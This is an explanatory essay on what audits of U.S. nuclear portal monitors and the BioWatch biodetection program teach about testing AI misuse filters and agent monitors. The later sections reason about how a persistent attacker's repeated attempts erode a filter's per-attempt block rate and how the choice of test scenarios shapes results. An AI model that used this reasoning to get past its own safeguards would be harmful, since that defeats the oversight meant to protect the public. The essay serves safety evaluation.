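# What evaluations of nuclear and biological detection programs teach about testing AI safety measures

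## The detection programs and the bodies that evaluated them

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and the anthrax letters that infected 22 people and killed five that autumn, the United States government built two large systems to detect weapons that terrorists might use next. Customs officers began installing radiation portal monitors, fixed detectors that trucks and cargo containers pass through, at ports and border crossings. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002, set up BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to give early warning if someone releases a dangerous microbe over a city. No publicly known attack has yet tested either system.

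That good fortune makes the two systems hard to judge, because nobody can measure how often a portal monitor stops nuclear weapons if no smuggler has tried to bring one in. Congress still had to decide whether to keep funding them. For more than a decade, auditors, scientific committees and laboratories tried to establish how well the detectors would work, and mostly found that nobody could tell. Their reports are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI developers also use filters, monitors and special training to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, and need evidence that would justify trusting such measures beforehand.

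### How a portal monitor screens a truck

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Its report *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) describes a screening procedure with up to four stages. A truck entering the country first drives through a portal monitor. If the monitor registers radiation above a set threshold, it alarms, and officers of U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which staffs the crossings, send the truck for a second inspection. There it passes through another portal monitor to confirm the first reading, and an officer uses a handheld device to identify the isotope, the particular kind of atom giving off the radiation. If that reading is inconclusive, the officer sends it to CBP's laboratory service, which has more software and trained experts. Officers must pursue every alarm until they are convinced that the vehicle, its occupants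 and its cargo pose no threat.

The later stages exist because the first monitor cannot tell one source of radiation from another. It detects radiation with a slab of polyvinyl toluene (PVT), a plastic that gives off light when radiation strikes it. The monitor counts the flashes and compares the count with the threshold. Cat litter, ceramic tiles and granite all contain a little natural radioactivity, and a full load of any of them can set off the alarm. CBP can raise the threshold to reduce these innocent alarms, but doing so always makes the monitor less sensitive to the nuclear materials it is meant to find.

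DHS hoped that the advanced spectroscopic portal (ASP), a more expensive monitor, would detect radiation and identify its source in one pass. The ASP used technology similar to the handheld device's, with more detectors, more elaborate software and a larger library of radiation signatures to compare readings against. DHS considered using it both as the monitor that every truck drives through and as the instrument for the second inspection.

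A correct alarm at the first monitor stops a weapon only if officers also draw the right conclusion from the checks that follow. In an invented example, if the first monitor alarmed for 90% of trucks carrying a certain material, and the later stages correctly identified the material in 90% of those trucks, the whole procedure would stop 81% of the trucks carrying it. The detection rate in one instrument's brochure is therefore rather weak evidence of a port's safety.

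### How BioWatch samples the air

BioWatch has no equivalent of the officer with the handheld device standing a few metres away. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), it consists of about 600 collectors, most of them outdoors, in more than 30 areas of the country. Each collector is a pump that draws air through a filter. Local workers retrieve the filters by hand and take them to a state or local public health laboratory, where technicians search them for the genetic material of five biological agents. (The program in fact watches for six, but treats two close relatives as one.)

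The laboratory method is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Technicians heat the sample to separate the two strands, and an enzyme then builds a new partner for each strand, which doubles the amount. They repeat the cycle 30 or 40 times. Thirty perfect doublings would turn a single copy into about a billion, enough to measure. The test also depends on choosing a stretch that occurs in the dangerous organism and, ideally, in nothing else found in city air.

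For that reason the laboratory works in two steps. Technicians first run one screening test, or assay, for each of the five agents. If a screening assay is positive, they verify it with several more assays that look for other stretches of the same agent's DNA. If verification is also positive, the program calls the result a BioWatch Actionable Result, or BAR. A BAR means only that verified genetic material from a monitored agent was on the filter. The material could have a natural source, because several of these agents live in American soil and animals. A local committee of public health officials, first responders and others then decides, together with DHS, whether the result indicates a danger and what to do about it.

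The whole sequence takes 12 to 36 hours, with up to 24 hours for sampling, four for transport, and eight for laboratory work. A microbe that lands on the filter at the start of a sampling period can stay there for a day before anyone collects it. Most later attempts to replace the system were meant to shorten that delay.

### From rapid deployment to the position in 2026

The President announced BioWatch in his 2003 State of the Union address, and within 80 days DHS had collectors operating in 20 metropolitan areas, using equipment adapted from other air-monitoring programs. GAO links the haste to the urgency officials felt, when the department was new, to field useful technology even if it was immature. In 2005 DHS added ten more areas, indoor collectors in three places it considered especially threatened, and spare capacity for large events such as political conventions. The enlarged network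 is called BioWatch Gen-2. A committee of the National Academies, which assemble scientists to advise the government, concluded in 2011 that the pace of the first deployment had not allowed sufficient testing of the system or its parts.

DHS had by then spent years on a successor, Gen-3. It was to be an automated detector that would collect air, analyse it every four to six hours and send the results to officials without anyone handling a filter. DHS invited bids in 2008, received five and gave contracts to two companies, whose machines it tested between May 2010 and June 2011. It cancelled Gen-3 in April 2014, saying that the gain over Gen-2 did not justify the cost, and made Gen-2 the official program.

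The ASP, the planned replacement for the PVT monitor, had a similar history. DHS's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office began developing it in 2005. Congress, concerned about its price and performance, barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". The office expected to finish the required tests by September 2008. Problems fitting the monitors into port routines caused the longest delays, and by mid-2009 DHS had suspended the trials at working ports and crossings. It cancelled the ASP in October 2011.

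In both cases, the older system outlasted the newer one. For BioWatch at least, DHS kept a system it had fielded with too little testing and dropped one that had gone through more than a year of formal trials. An installed system has staff, budgets and city governments that are used to it, and it can stay in use without passing a test, so this outcome need not involve anything improper.

In December 2017 DHS merged its nuclear detection office and the health office that ran BioWatch into a new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, and Congress wrote the office into law a year later. In *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Currie (2021) testified for GAO to a House subcommittee that DHS had sought enhancements and replacements for BioWatch since the program began, "without success".

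That office no longer exists. The administration proposed dismantling it in its fiscal year 2026 budget request, and Congress agreed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The year's appropriations act, Public Law 119-86, gives the office no money of its own and lets DHS distribute its functions. According to the act's explanatory statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, CBP received the portal monitor program and a companion program for replacing monitors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) received $83.7 million for the Biological Support Program, and DHS's research directorate took over the development of new detectors. U.S. Congress (2026) gave this statement the standing of a conference report, except for its passages on immigration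 enforcement and border security operations.

The list of transfers does not mention BioWatch by name, but two funding notices from 2026 leave little doubt that the program continues. DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), open from April 16 to May 6, offered $10 million in about 20 awards to local bodies in 17 named areas, including Phoenix, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Houston. Recipients had to be able to collect samples at any hour and deliver them to a laboratory. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* lists an expected $35 million and up to 40 awards, and describes the same design of collectors that monitor the air continuously. The 2015 network covered thirty-odd areas, but the April notice was a limited one, so its shorter list does not prove that the network has shrunk.

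DHS is still pursuing newer equipment. In September, FedScoop's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026) reported that Julie Brewer, a senior official in the research directorate, said about 16 detection technologies were being tested in the New York subway. It also reported that the department might add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle.

### Who did the evaluating

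Four kinds of body supplied nearly all the public evidence about these programs, and they did quite different work.

GAO staff answer questions from members of Congress by examining documents, interviewing officials and checking what a department did against a recognised standard. They do not usually test equipment. For the ASP audit, they analysed test plans and results and watched one day of trials at each of two sites. For the BioWatch audit, which ran from December 2013 to October 2015, they reviewed test reports and computer modelling studies with hired experts in microbiology and the behaviour of airborne particles. GAO therefore judges the evidence about a detector, and if that evidence is poor, it cannot determine whether the detector works. It also cannot compel a department to follow its advice. DHS rejected some of its advice on the ASP in 2009 and broadly accepted its advice on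 BioWatch in 2015. According to Currie, 10 of 16 recommendations on these and related programs were still open in July 2021.

The National Academies contribute scientific authority through committees of outside specialists. These committees produced a framework for testing biological detectors in 2004 and evaluated BioWatch as a whole in 2011. They also criticised DHS's method for estimating the risk of a biological attack and held a workshop on automatic detection technologies. GAO's auditors learned much of what they knew about proper testing from these panels. GAO used the 2004 framework as one of its standards when it assessed BioWatch in 2015. It had also worked with the Academies to draw up its list of best practices for developmental testing (testing to find and fix faults during design).

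The DHS inspector general is an auditor inside the department who answers to Congress as well as to the Secretary. An inspector general usually checks whether officials run a program as law and policy require, including whether they follow their procedures, keep records and spend the money as intended. These checks are valuable, but a program can pass all of them and still fail to detect anything.

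The Department of Energy's national laboratories did much of the technical work, including modelling biological attacks for DHS and testing equipment. The department also wrote the guidance that CBP used to set the alarm thresholds of its first PVT monitors. This work made the laboratories indispensable but somewhat less independent. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for instance, one group was refining the software of the PVT monitors while the laboratory hosted trials of their possible replacement, the ASP. GAO did not accuse anyone there of bias. But people who know enough to test a radiation detector have often helped to build one, and AI has the same shortage of knowledgeable outsiders.

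### What the evaluators measured

A detector can fail to signal when it should or give a false alarm, and each measure in the reports describes one of these two failures. GAO defines three of these measures for a single BioWatch detector, by which it means one collector and the laboratory work on its filter. Probability of detection is the chance that the detector signals when the agent is present in the surrounding air at a given concentration. The limit of detection is the lowest concentration that the detector finds with a stated reliability. Specificity is the chance that it gives a negative result when the agent is absent.

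Suppose that a laboratory tests a detector at four concentrations, with these invented results:

| Concentration of agent (units) | Trials | Positive results | What the trials measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 | Specificity: 99.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | Probability of detection: 20% |
| 50 | 100 | 80 | Probability of detection: 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 96 | Probability of detection: 96% |

This detector's probability of detection varies with concentration, so a claim that it is "96 percent effective" is meaningless without the conditions. Its limit of detection depends on the reliability the buyer requires, and is 100 units at 95 percent reliability but 50 units at 80 percent. Even with a specificity of 99.5 percent, 600 such detectors, each analysed once a day, would produce about three false positives a day.

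A false alarm is any alarm raised when no attack is under way, even if the measurement was correct. If a collector picks up a monitored bacterium that lives naturally in the local soil, the laboratory's positive result is correct, but for the city it is still a false alarm. Likewise, a PVT monitor that reacts to a load of tiles has measured the radiation correctly. Better chemistry or electronics will not remove such alarms unless the device can also distinguish the harmless source from the dangerous one, which the ASP was meant to do.

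GAO distinguishes three levels at which BioWatch can be assessed. The lowest level is the components: the collector, the recovery of the sample, the washing of particles off the filter, the extraction of DNA and the assay. Losses at each step multiply, so if the filter kept half of the particles and washing recovered half of those, even a perfect assay would have only a quarter of the original particles to work with. The middle level is the complete detector, which the table above describes. The top level is the whole array of collectors across a city, where the probability of detection also depends on where the attacker releases the agent, how much of it there is, which way the wind blows and how many collectors are in the path. The public cares about this top level, but nobody can test it directly because nobody may release live anthrax over a city.

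### "Not shown to work" and "shown not to work"

GAO's central finding in 2015 was that DHS "lacks reliable information" about BioWatch Gen-2's ability to detect an attack. This finding concerns what DHS knew, not whether BioWatch works. It is compatible with a system that would catch nearly every large attack and with one that would catch hardly any. DHS officials maintained that the system could detect a catastrophic attack. GAO replied that no analysis had combined the test results and modelling in a way that would support this claim.

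The evaluations found some actual failures. One of the two Gen-3 candidates did not meet the program's requirements in one trial and dropped out of the remaining trials. In port trials, the ASP showed faults that DHS could not dismiss. But for the systems in daily use, evaluators mostly concluded only that nobody had shown they worked.

A device that has failed needs repair or replacement, while one of unknown quality needs a test. GAO therefore advised DHS to hold off on upgrades to Gen-2 until it had established what the existing system could do. Officials are apt to make the opposite mistake from the critics and assume that an unproven system works because nothing has shown it to fail. How much a lack of evidence should count against a program depends on whether anyone could have gathered the evidence. No one is to blame for the lack of tests of the whole system with live agents, because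 DHS could not release the agents outdoors and in 2015 no chamber existed that could hold such a test. But DHS could have set the level of performance it needed and compared its test results with that level. Its failure to do so after twelve years of operation counts against the program, though it is not evidence that the collectors fail.

### AI safety measures and the missing record

An AI safety measure is any technique, rule or procedure intended to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. One example is a misuse filter, a program that scans requests to an AI model and the model's answers, and blocks exchanges that would help somebody do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Another is a monitor, which tracks what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) does and alerts a person or halts the work if the agent does something forbidden.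 A third is a training method that changes the model, for example by rewarding it during development for refusing dangerous requests.

The vocabulary of detection applies well to AI filters and monitors. A filter's probability of detection is the share of dangerous requests it blocks, which varies with subject, language and wording, just as a BioWatch detector's varies with the concentration of the pathogen. A filter gives a false alarm when it blocks a pharmacology student's ordinary question. Unlike a portal monitor, it often acts on its own, with no officer at hand to take a second look. An AI monitor that sends alerts to people is closer to BioWatch, since its value depends on how quickly and sensibly they respond.

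The vocabulary doesn't fit training methods well. A training method gives no signal, so it has no true or false alarms. An evaluator also can't remove it and leave the model otherwise unchanged, whereas switching off a portal monitor doesn't alter the truck. An evaluator can compare the trained model with a version without the training and count how often each does the harmful thing, but the training may also have changed the model's behaviour in situations that nobody thought to include in the comparison.

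All these measures, when their purpose is to prevent a rare catastrophe, share a difficulty with the detection programs. The proportion of attacks that a safeguard stops is the number stopped divided by the number attempted, which is undefined if there have been no attempts. In a year when nobody attacks a city, a network that would detect nine attacks in ten and a network that would detect one in ten will both report no attacks. Years without attacks are therefore evidence that attacks are rare, but not evidence of how well the network would detect one. A safeguard may also work by deterrence, and attackers who are deterred do not report it.

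Ordinary operation does produce a long record of false alarms. From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch declared 149 actionable results, and nobody linked any of them to an attack. This record shows that the system can detect some genetic material under real conditions and gives a fair idea of the burden on local officials, but it provides almost no information about the probability of detecting an attack. Running a safeguard of this kind for longer improves its operators' estimate of the burden but barely changes their estimate of its value.

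AI developers have one advantage. People try to misuse AI models all the time, for fraud, harassment and much else, so a filter against common misuse builds up a record of real attempts, and reviewers can check a sample of them to see what it missed. The record is much harder to interpret for catastrophic misuse. A company can report how many requests about dangerous microbes its filter blocked last month, but those requests will have come from students, novelists, researchers and testers, and may include none from anyone who could have carried out an attack, so the number blocked doesn't measure how many catastrophes the filter prevented. Success against common misuse predicts success against the rare kind only to the extent that the two are similar, and a capable attacker who prepares for months may have little in common with most users.

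## Stating what the safeguard must do

In 2013 the Dugway Proving Ground, a military test site in Utah, released killed microbes into a chamber and estimated BioWatch Gen-2's limits of detection, the lowest concentrations it could detect. DHS could not interpret these limits because it had no performance requirement to compare them with. A performance requirement is the measurable level that a safeguard must reach to serve its purpose. A limit of 50 units would be excellent if an attack filled the streets with 5,000 units, but useless if it left only five. Under DHS's own guidance, program managers should set such requirements before testing, as defence agencies routinely do.

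DHS officials told GAO that BioWatch had to detect catastrophic attacks, meaning those that cause 10,000 casualties (people who fall ill, whether or not they die). This objective describes an attack on a city, but a laboratory can measure only how one detector responds to the air around it. Twelve years after the first collectors were installed, DHS had still not worked out what a single detector must do for the network to meet the objective.

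### From 10,000 casualties to one detector

The missing calculation would start with DHS choosing how reliably the city-wide array must detect attacks, such as catching 90% of those that cause 10,000 casualties. Modellers would then estimate how a cloud of that size spreads and how much of it reaches the collectors. DHS could use these estimates to set the concentration at which each detector must work, and how reliably. Finally, engineers would divide the tolerable losses among the filter, the washing, the DNA extraction and the assay.

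Suppose, as an invented example, that the cloud usually passes over three collectors. The network misses the attack only if all three miss it, so if each detects the cloud with probability *p*, independently of the others, the network's chance of detecting the attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. This reaches 90% when *p* is about 54%. If the collectors stood farther apart, so that the cloud passed over only one, that collector would need a 90% chance of detecting it. A detector with a 70% chance is therefore good enough for the first layout but too weak for the second. No chamber test can reveal this, because the difference lies in where the collectors stand.

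DHS had parts of this calculation. Of the four main tests of Gen-2, one covered the complete detector, three covered components, and none covered the array. DHS also ran regular quality checks. Technicians added a known amount of killed agent to filters and confirmed that the laboratory found it. The pass mark was based on the system's past performance, so these checks show whether the laboratory has got worse, but a system that had never been good enough would still pass.

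For the array, DHS relied on computer models. Sandia National Laboratories simulated attacks on imaginary networks, with a range of possible sensitivities and every collector in the best possible place. This was a sensible way to study whether a city does better with a few sensitive detectors or many weaker ones. It could not show how well the real network would do, since the real collectors may not be in the best places. A second group of models, which helped DHS choose sites, included a measured sensitivity, but the measurement dated from 2004, covered one of the five agents, and came from a different version of the system than the one in use.

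The National Academies' *Enhancing BioWatch Capabilities Through Technology and Collaboration* (2017) records a 2016 workshop at which Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, discussed these studies. He thought the laboratories had done their best with the information they had, but had concentrated on the whole system's probability of detection and paid less attention to what the detectors had to be able to do.

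### Two ways to score a network

Even with a complete model, DHS would have had to choose a score. The BioWatch program preferred the fraction of population protected, or Fp. To calculate it, modellers simulate many attacks and find the share that the network detects, giving more weight to attacks that infect more people. The alternative, which Sandia had used in a few studies, was the plain probability of detection, or Pd, for attacks that cause more than 10,000 casualties.

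The two can differ widely. Suppose one of ten simulated attacks infects 500,000 people, the other nine infect 20,000 each, and each attack is weighted by the number infected. The table shows the scores of two hypothetical networks.

| Network | Attacks detected | Fp | Pd above 10,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the largest | 74% | 10% |
| B | All except the largest | 26% | 90% |

DHS officials defended Fp by arguing that BioWatch has a public health mission, so its score should reflect how many people an attack infects. This argument has some merit. Most people would rather have network A, which misses 180,000 infections, than network B, which misses 500,000. Pd also has an arbitrary cutoff, since an attack with 9,900 casualties counts for nothing and one with 10,100 counts as much as one with a million. GAO replied that Pd also reflects public health, through its threshold,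 and is easy to explain. Its main objection was that DHS had stated its objective as a threshold and then adopted a score that could not show whether the network met that objective. Network A, for example, would have an Fp of 74% but would fail to detect nine out of ten catastrophic attacks.

If DHS believed that Fp measured what it cared about, it could have rewritten the objective to match, for example by requiring an Fp of at least 80% in every city. Either score could have been the basis of a requirement, but DHS stated its objective in one measure and its results in another, and set no minimum for either.

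In its formal reply in 2015, DHS accepted the advice to set requirements but said its completed tests already established the system's capabilities and would supply "baseline performance requirements" for future improvements. Such a baseline helps show whether an upgrade improves the system, but GAO pointed out that it does not show whether the present system, or any later one, can detect the attacks it is meant to detect. DHS also said modellers had already incorporated the test results, which contradicted what the program's own officials had told the auditors. To address the difference between Fp and Pd, DHS promised only to consider more modelling if the two scores turned out to diverge significantly.

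### How many spores make a catastrophe

An objective stated in casualties is also hard to interpret because it depends on how infectious the agent is, which nobody knows precisely for anthrax. The best estimates come from experiments on nonhuman primates, and researchers at Sandia told GAO that even these are very uncertain. Sandia's models used ranges of values for many other uncertain quantities, but for the infectious doses of all five agents they used single values supplied by DHS.

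An error in the assumed infectious dose changes which attacks count as catastrophic. If anthrax is less infectious than modeled, an attacker must release more of it to make 10,000 people ill, and a larger release is easier to detect, so the network performs better than DHS thinks. If anthrax is more infectious, a smaller release that is harder to detect will do the same harm, so the network performs worse than DHS thinks.

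The effect can be large. Suppose three copies of the invented detector from the previous section, which signalled in 80% of trials at 50 units and in 20% at 10 units, are in the path of the cloud. If a 10,000-casualty attack produces 50 units at each detector, the network detects it 99% of the time. If the agent is five times as infectious, a release one-fifth the size causes the same casualties but produces 10 units at each detector, and the network detects the attack 49% of the time, although the detectors and their test results are the same.

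GAO accepted that better estimates of the dose might not exist, but criticised DHS for not telling decision makers how much depended on the estimates. A requirement can allow for the uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible dose, so that a network which passes will do at least as well if the true dose is more favourable. DHS agreed to gather what it knew about the uncertainties into one document by the end of April 2016, though it maintained that it already understood them well enough.

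### Gen-3 and the requirement that came from the technology

DHS did write requirements for Gen-3, the planned automatic replacement. Five were mandatory, covering which agents the machine detected, how sensitive it was, how quickly it gave a result, how much of the time it was working, and how often it gave a false positive. The problem was where the requirements had come from.

Under DHS's rules, a program begins with a mission needs statement, which describes what the department cannot yet do and why that matters, without naming a solution. Officials are then supposed to compare possible solutions. For Gen-3, DHS chose the solution first. By March 2008 the department's planning guidance already called for an automatic detector in all major cities, with a warning time under six hours and less than half the operating cost per site. Officials completed the mission needs statement in October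 2009, a few weeks before DHS approved the purchase. They told GAO in its 2012 audit that they had about six weeks to prepare this and the other required documents, which would normally take at least eight months. They also said the department had told them to go ahead because it already agreed on the solution. The statement presented replacing every existing collector with an automatic detector as the only workable course.

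The sensitivity requirement had a similar origin. Program officials said they had based it on what they thought the technology could theoretically achieve, and DHS later called it a "technology push" requirement. In-house specialists set the figure by collective judgement, without involving the state and local health officials who would have to act on the results, and without models that could have tied sensitivity to lives saved.

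The tested machine then missed the sensitivity requirement by orders of magnitude, needing far more of an agent in the air before it would signal. DHS could not tell whether the machine had to be improved, because nobody had shown that protecting the public required that much sensitivity. The program therefore asked Sandia to work out how much was needed. The study, finished in January 2012, convinced program officials that they could relax the requirement without much effect on public health, since Gen-3's speed would make up for its lower sensitivity.

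The argument from speed is reasonable, because treatment for anthrax works better the earlier it starts. But it justified the new figure by comparison with Gen-2, on the grounds that a faster Gen-3 detector could be less sensitive and still save as many lives. GAO observed in 2015 that nobody had linked Gen-2's performance to a clear objective either, so the revised requirement was no better grounded than Gen-2 itself. DHS disagreed and said that it had linked the change to a reduction in casualties. Whoever is right, a buyer who lowers a requirement after a system has failed to meet it will find it hard to persuade outsiders that the reason was scientific. DHS concluded in its own review of the program that it should explain such changes better, so that people would not think it was adjusting the requirements to suit the supplier.

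The requirement on false positives was also ambiguous. DHS set the limit at one in 10 million but did not specify what the 10 million counted. It planned 2,322 detectors, each of which would analyse the air eight times a day. If the limit applied to each analysis, the network would produce a false positive about every 18 months. If it applied to each detector for each day, the interval would be almost 12 years. The difference would matter to city officials deciding whether to close an airport after a detection.

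The limit's other fault was that DHS could not test it. According to the program's documents, a full demonstration would have taken 33.5 years of operational testing. DHS officials argued that a test must be possible at reasonable cost and that national security came first. GAO suggested that DHS find a different measure or stop calling the limit essential, and the program had already proposed to remove it from the list of essential requirements. Even a strict limit does not protect the buyer if no affordable test can check whether it is met.

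### The criteria for the ASP

Congress had left DHS to decide what would count as a "significant increase in operational effectiveness" for the ASP. In July 2008 the nuclear detection office, CBP and the department's management directorate issued six criteria. Four were for primary inspection, at the first monitor, and two were for secondary inspection, after an alarm.

| Inspection | Situation | What the ASP had to achieve |
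|---|---|---|
| Primary | Weapons-usable nuclear material, no natural radioactivity in the cargo | At least as high a probability of a correct outcome as the PVT monitor, and better performance for highly enriched uranium |
| Primary | Weapons-usable nuclear material together with natural radioactivity | A higher probability of a correct outcome than the whole existing procedure |
| Primary | Medical or industrial isotopes that need a licence | At least as high a probability of a correct outcome as the PVT monitor |
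| Primary | Natural radioactivity only | At least 80% fewer trucks sent for further inspection |
| Secondary | Weapons-usable nuclear material | At most half the handheld device's probability of misidentifying the material or missing it |
| Secondary | Trucks that pose no threat | A shorter average time to release them |

The criteria had merits. DHS issued them before the main tests, and a supplier's machine had to meet every criterion for a given kind of inspection. Several of them concern whether the truck is handled correctly, which matters more to a port than whether the screen shows the right reading. The 80% figure came from discussions with CBP about how much relief its officers needed. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, where PVT monitors gave up to about 600 innocent alarms a day, an 80% reduction would have left about 120.

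A machine could also fail the criteria. When CBP tried one supplier's ASP at working crossings in early 2009, the new monitor sent more vehicles to secondary inspection overall than the old one did, and CBP suspended the trial after two weeks. DHS thought that adjusting the alarm settings would solve the problem, but the criteria required 80% fewer referrals, so the result was clearly unsatisfactory.

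The criteria were much weaker for highly enriched uranium, the material that PVT monitors have most trouble detecting. The ASP had to show "improved performance", but the criteria didn't state how much. Read literally, an increase in the probability of detection from 40% to 41% would be enough, if the test was large enough to establish it. The ASP also had to show this improvement only at the PVT monitors' existing alarm settings, which assumed light shielding around the material. The criteria required no improvement for plutonium, because the nuclear detection office considered the PVT monitors good enough at finding it. GAO concluded that DHS was asking for a marginal gain in detecting the material that is hardest to detect and a large gain in convenience.

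DHS replied in March 2009 that its offices had agreed on a "meaningful set of criteria", and that uranium detection should be judged across primary and secondary inspection together. This is right as a general principle, since a truck must get past both. But as GAO pointed out, the criterion DHS itself had written for uranium in primary inspection compared the ASP with the PVT monitor alone.

Another limitation of all six criteria is that they compare one piece of equipment with another. None sets the share of smuggled uranium that a port must catch, so an ASP could have met all six and still missed most shipments. Congress had asked for a comparison, which is the right way to choose between two monitors but cannot show whether either is good enough.

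### Single attempts and whole attacks on an AI model

AI developers can also rely on a test score that doesn't show whether a safeguard achieves its purpose. Suppose a misuse filter stops 99% of the harmful requests in a test. That figure describes a single attempt, just as Dugway's figures described a single detector, but an attacker who fails may try again. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and the filter stops each with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of stopping them all and a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

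| Attempts stopped | Chance that at least one of 10 gets through | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The same formula applies to the three BioWatch collectors, but there it favors the defender. Several collectors in the path of a cloud give the defender several chances to notice one attack, so the network is more likely to detect it than any single collector. With a filter, it is the attacker who gets several chances, so protection against a persistent attacker is worse than the test score.

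The 63% is no better a measure of safety than the 99%, because a filter that blocks 99% of attempts may stop almost every attack or hardly any. The 63% assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. A filter may block every version of one request, so that a hundred repetitions achieve nothing, or it may fail to cover a whole subject, so that the first attempt succeeds. The 63% also assumes that one answer is enough to do harm. If a plan needs correct answers to five separate questions, and the attacker gets one independent try at each, a 99% filter lets all five answers through only once in ten billion cases. The developer can also reduce the attacker's chances by closing an account after a few blocked requests.

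Under GAO's levels of assessment, the filter would be a component, and the complete safeguard would also include the model's training to refuse, the monitoring of accounts and the staff who respond to warnings. The level that matters to the public is the whole attack, by a person with a certain amount of skill, time and money who may use several accounts or several companies' models. Developers should specify requirements for that level first and then work down to the filter.

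### A requirement that a test could fail

GAO recommended requiring BioWatch to detect "attacks of defined types and sizes with specified probabilities". This form of requirement carries over to AI quite well. For example, a developer could require that skilled testers, each with 40 hours and up to 100 attempts, get a usable answer to any question on a fixed list in no more than one trial in twenty. This specifies the attacker, the effort, the harmful result and the rate, so testers can show that a safeguard fails to meet it. If they succeed in six trials out of twenty, the developer must improve the safeguard or explain openly why the requirement was wrong.

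Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. A framework is the natural place for a performance requirement, but only if somebody could show that the developer had missed it. If a developer promises "strong" safeguards, or a reduction of risk to an "acceptable" level, no test result can contradict the promise, because the developer also decides what counts as strong or acceptable. A promise to run certain tests before release is better, since outsiders can check whether the developer ran them, but the developer can keep it whatever the tests find. A promise that each new filter will outperform the last resembles the ASP criteria. Tests could show that the developer had broken it, but keeping it doesn't ensure that any of the filters is good enough.

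People disagree about who should decide what is good enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper on the military use of AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that this question must be answered before anyone claims a system is safe, and that AI companies have been answering it for themselves. They take nuclear power as their model. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found the study of technological risk, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should be no greater than the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing comparable for AI, and they reject average human performance as a substitute because AI systems fail in different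 and less predictable ways.

Their case is persuasive on the division of labour. The Gen-3 specialists who chose a sensitivity figure among themselves did, on a small scale, what Starr warned against. However, an annual death rate is hard to apply to deliberate misuse. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but the number of deaths from biological attacks depends on how many people attempt one, which nobody can estimate with any confidence. A requirement in the form recommended for BioWatch avoids this problem because it concerns what happens if an attack of a given kind occurs. Elected governments could still decide how high the probability of stopping it must be.

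The comparison with BioWatch becomes weaker at the next step. Modellers can estimate how many people a release of spores would make sick, with large but describable uncertainties, but no similar model links an AI system's harmful answer to a number of casualties. The nearest equivalent of the infectious dose is the amount of help that would turn a failed attack into a successful one, which varies with the recipient. A trained microbiologist may need one missing detail, while a beginner may fail even with a hundred pages of correct instructions. A new model may also give more useful help than the last, so that the same leak through the filter does more harm. A developer can set a requirement for the attacks it can describe, but it would have to revisit the requirement with each new model and could not yet estimate how many lives meeting it would save.

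## Choosing which attacks to test against

GAO advised DHS to require that BioWatch detect defined types of attack, but someone would still have had to choose the types. That choice can determine a test's result in advance. If a monitor always detects bare uranium but never detects well-shielded uranium, it scores 100% or 0% depending on which one the testers use.

Evaluations of portal monitors dealt mainly with two kinds of concealment. Shielding surrounds a radioactive source with material that absorbs part of its radiation before it reaches the detector. Masking obscures the source's signal with radiation from harmless cargo in the same truck.

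### Threat guidance written around the monitor

The alarm threshold of a PVT monitor depends on an assumption about how well smugglers will shield their material. The Department of Energy supplied this assumption in threat guidance it wrote in 2002 and 2003, when customs officers were starting to install the monitors. For the nuclear materials that are hardest to detect, the department assumed light shielding. The officials responsible told GAO that they did so because PVT monitors could detect little else, and not because of any analysis of what smugglers could do. For materials with a stronger signal they assumed more shielding, but never more than the contents of an average cargo container would provide.

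This was a reasonable way to set the monitors, since CBP had to put the threshold somewhere and would have gained nothing by aiming at material that the plastic could not register. But DHS then used the same thresholds to judge the ASP, even though they reflected what the plastic could detect rather than what smugglers might do. A claim that CBP's monitors caught 95% of the threats in the guidance (an invented figure) would have meant little more than that they caught 95% of what they were able to catch.

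### Where the ASP did better

In 2008 DHS's nuclear detection office compared the two monitors at the Nevada Test Site. Its testers deliberately covered a range of difficulty. In some scenarios both monitors detected the material every time, in others neither ever did, and several lay in between, so that the testers could estimate where detection stopped. For the materials that are hardest to detect, GAO reported these preliminary results:

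| Shielding around the material | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than the guidance assumed | Both monitors detected the material frequently |
| About what the guidance assumed | The ASP did better than the PVT monitor |
| Somewhat more than the guidance assumed | Both monitors had difficulty |
| Moderate or heavy | The office ran no tests |

The ASP's advantage was concentrated near the guidance level of shielding, which DHS had chosen as the standard for judging it. Both the ASP and the existing monitors often detected the material when there was slightly less shielding, and both had difficulty when there was slightly more. If DHS had tested only at the guidance level, the ASP would have looked like a large advance. GAO could see how narrow the gain was because the testers had also tried levels just above and below it.

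The office did not test moderate shielding because its officials already knew that both monitors would fail. Skipping the test saved money, but it left a gap in the results that readers could mistake for an open question. GAO filled the gap by concluding that the ASP would probably be no better than the PVT monitor at detecting these materials behind a realistic amount of shielding. Testers who skip a scenario because the safeguard is sure to fail should record it as a failure.

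The pattern was similar in secondary inspection. The ASP identified masked threats better than the handheld device did, but its advantage appeared to shrink as the testers added shielding.

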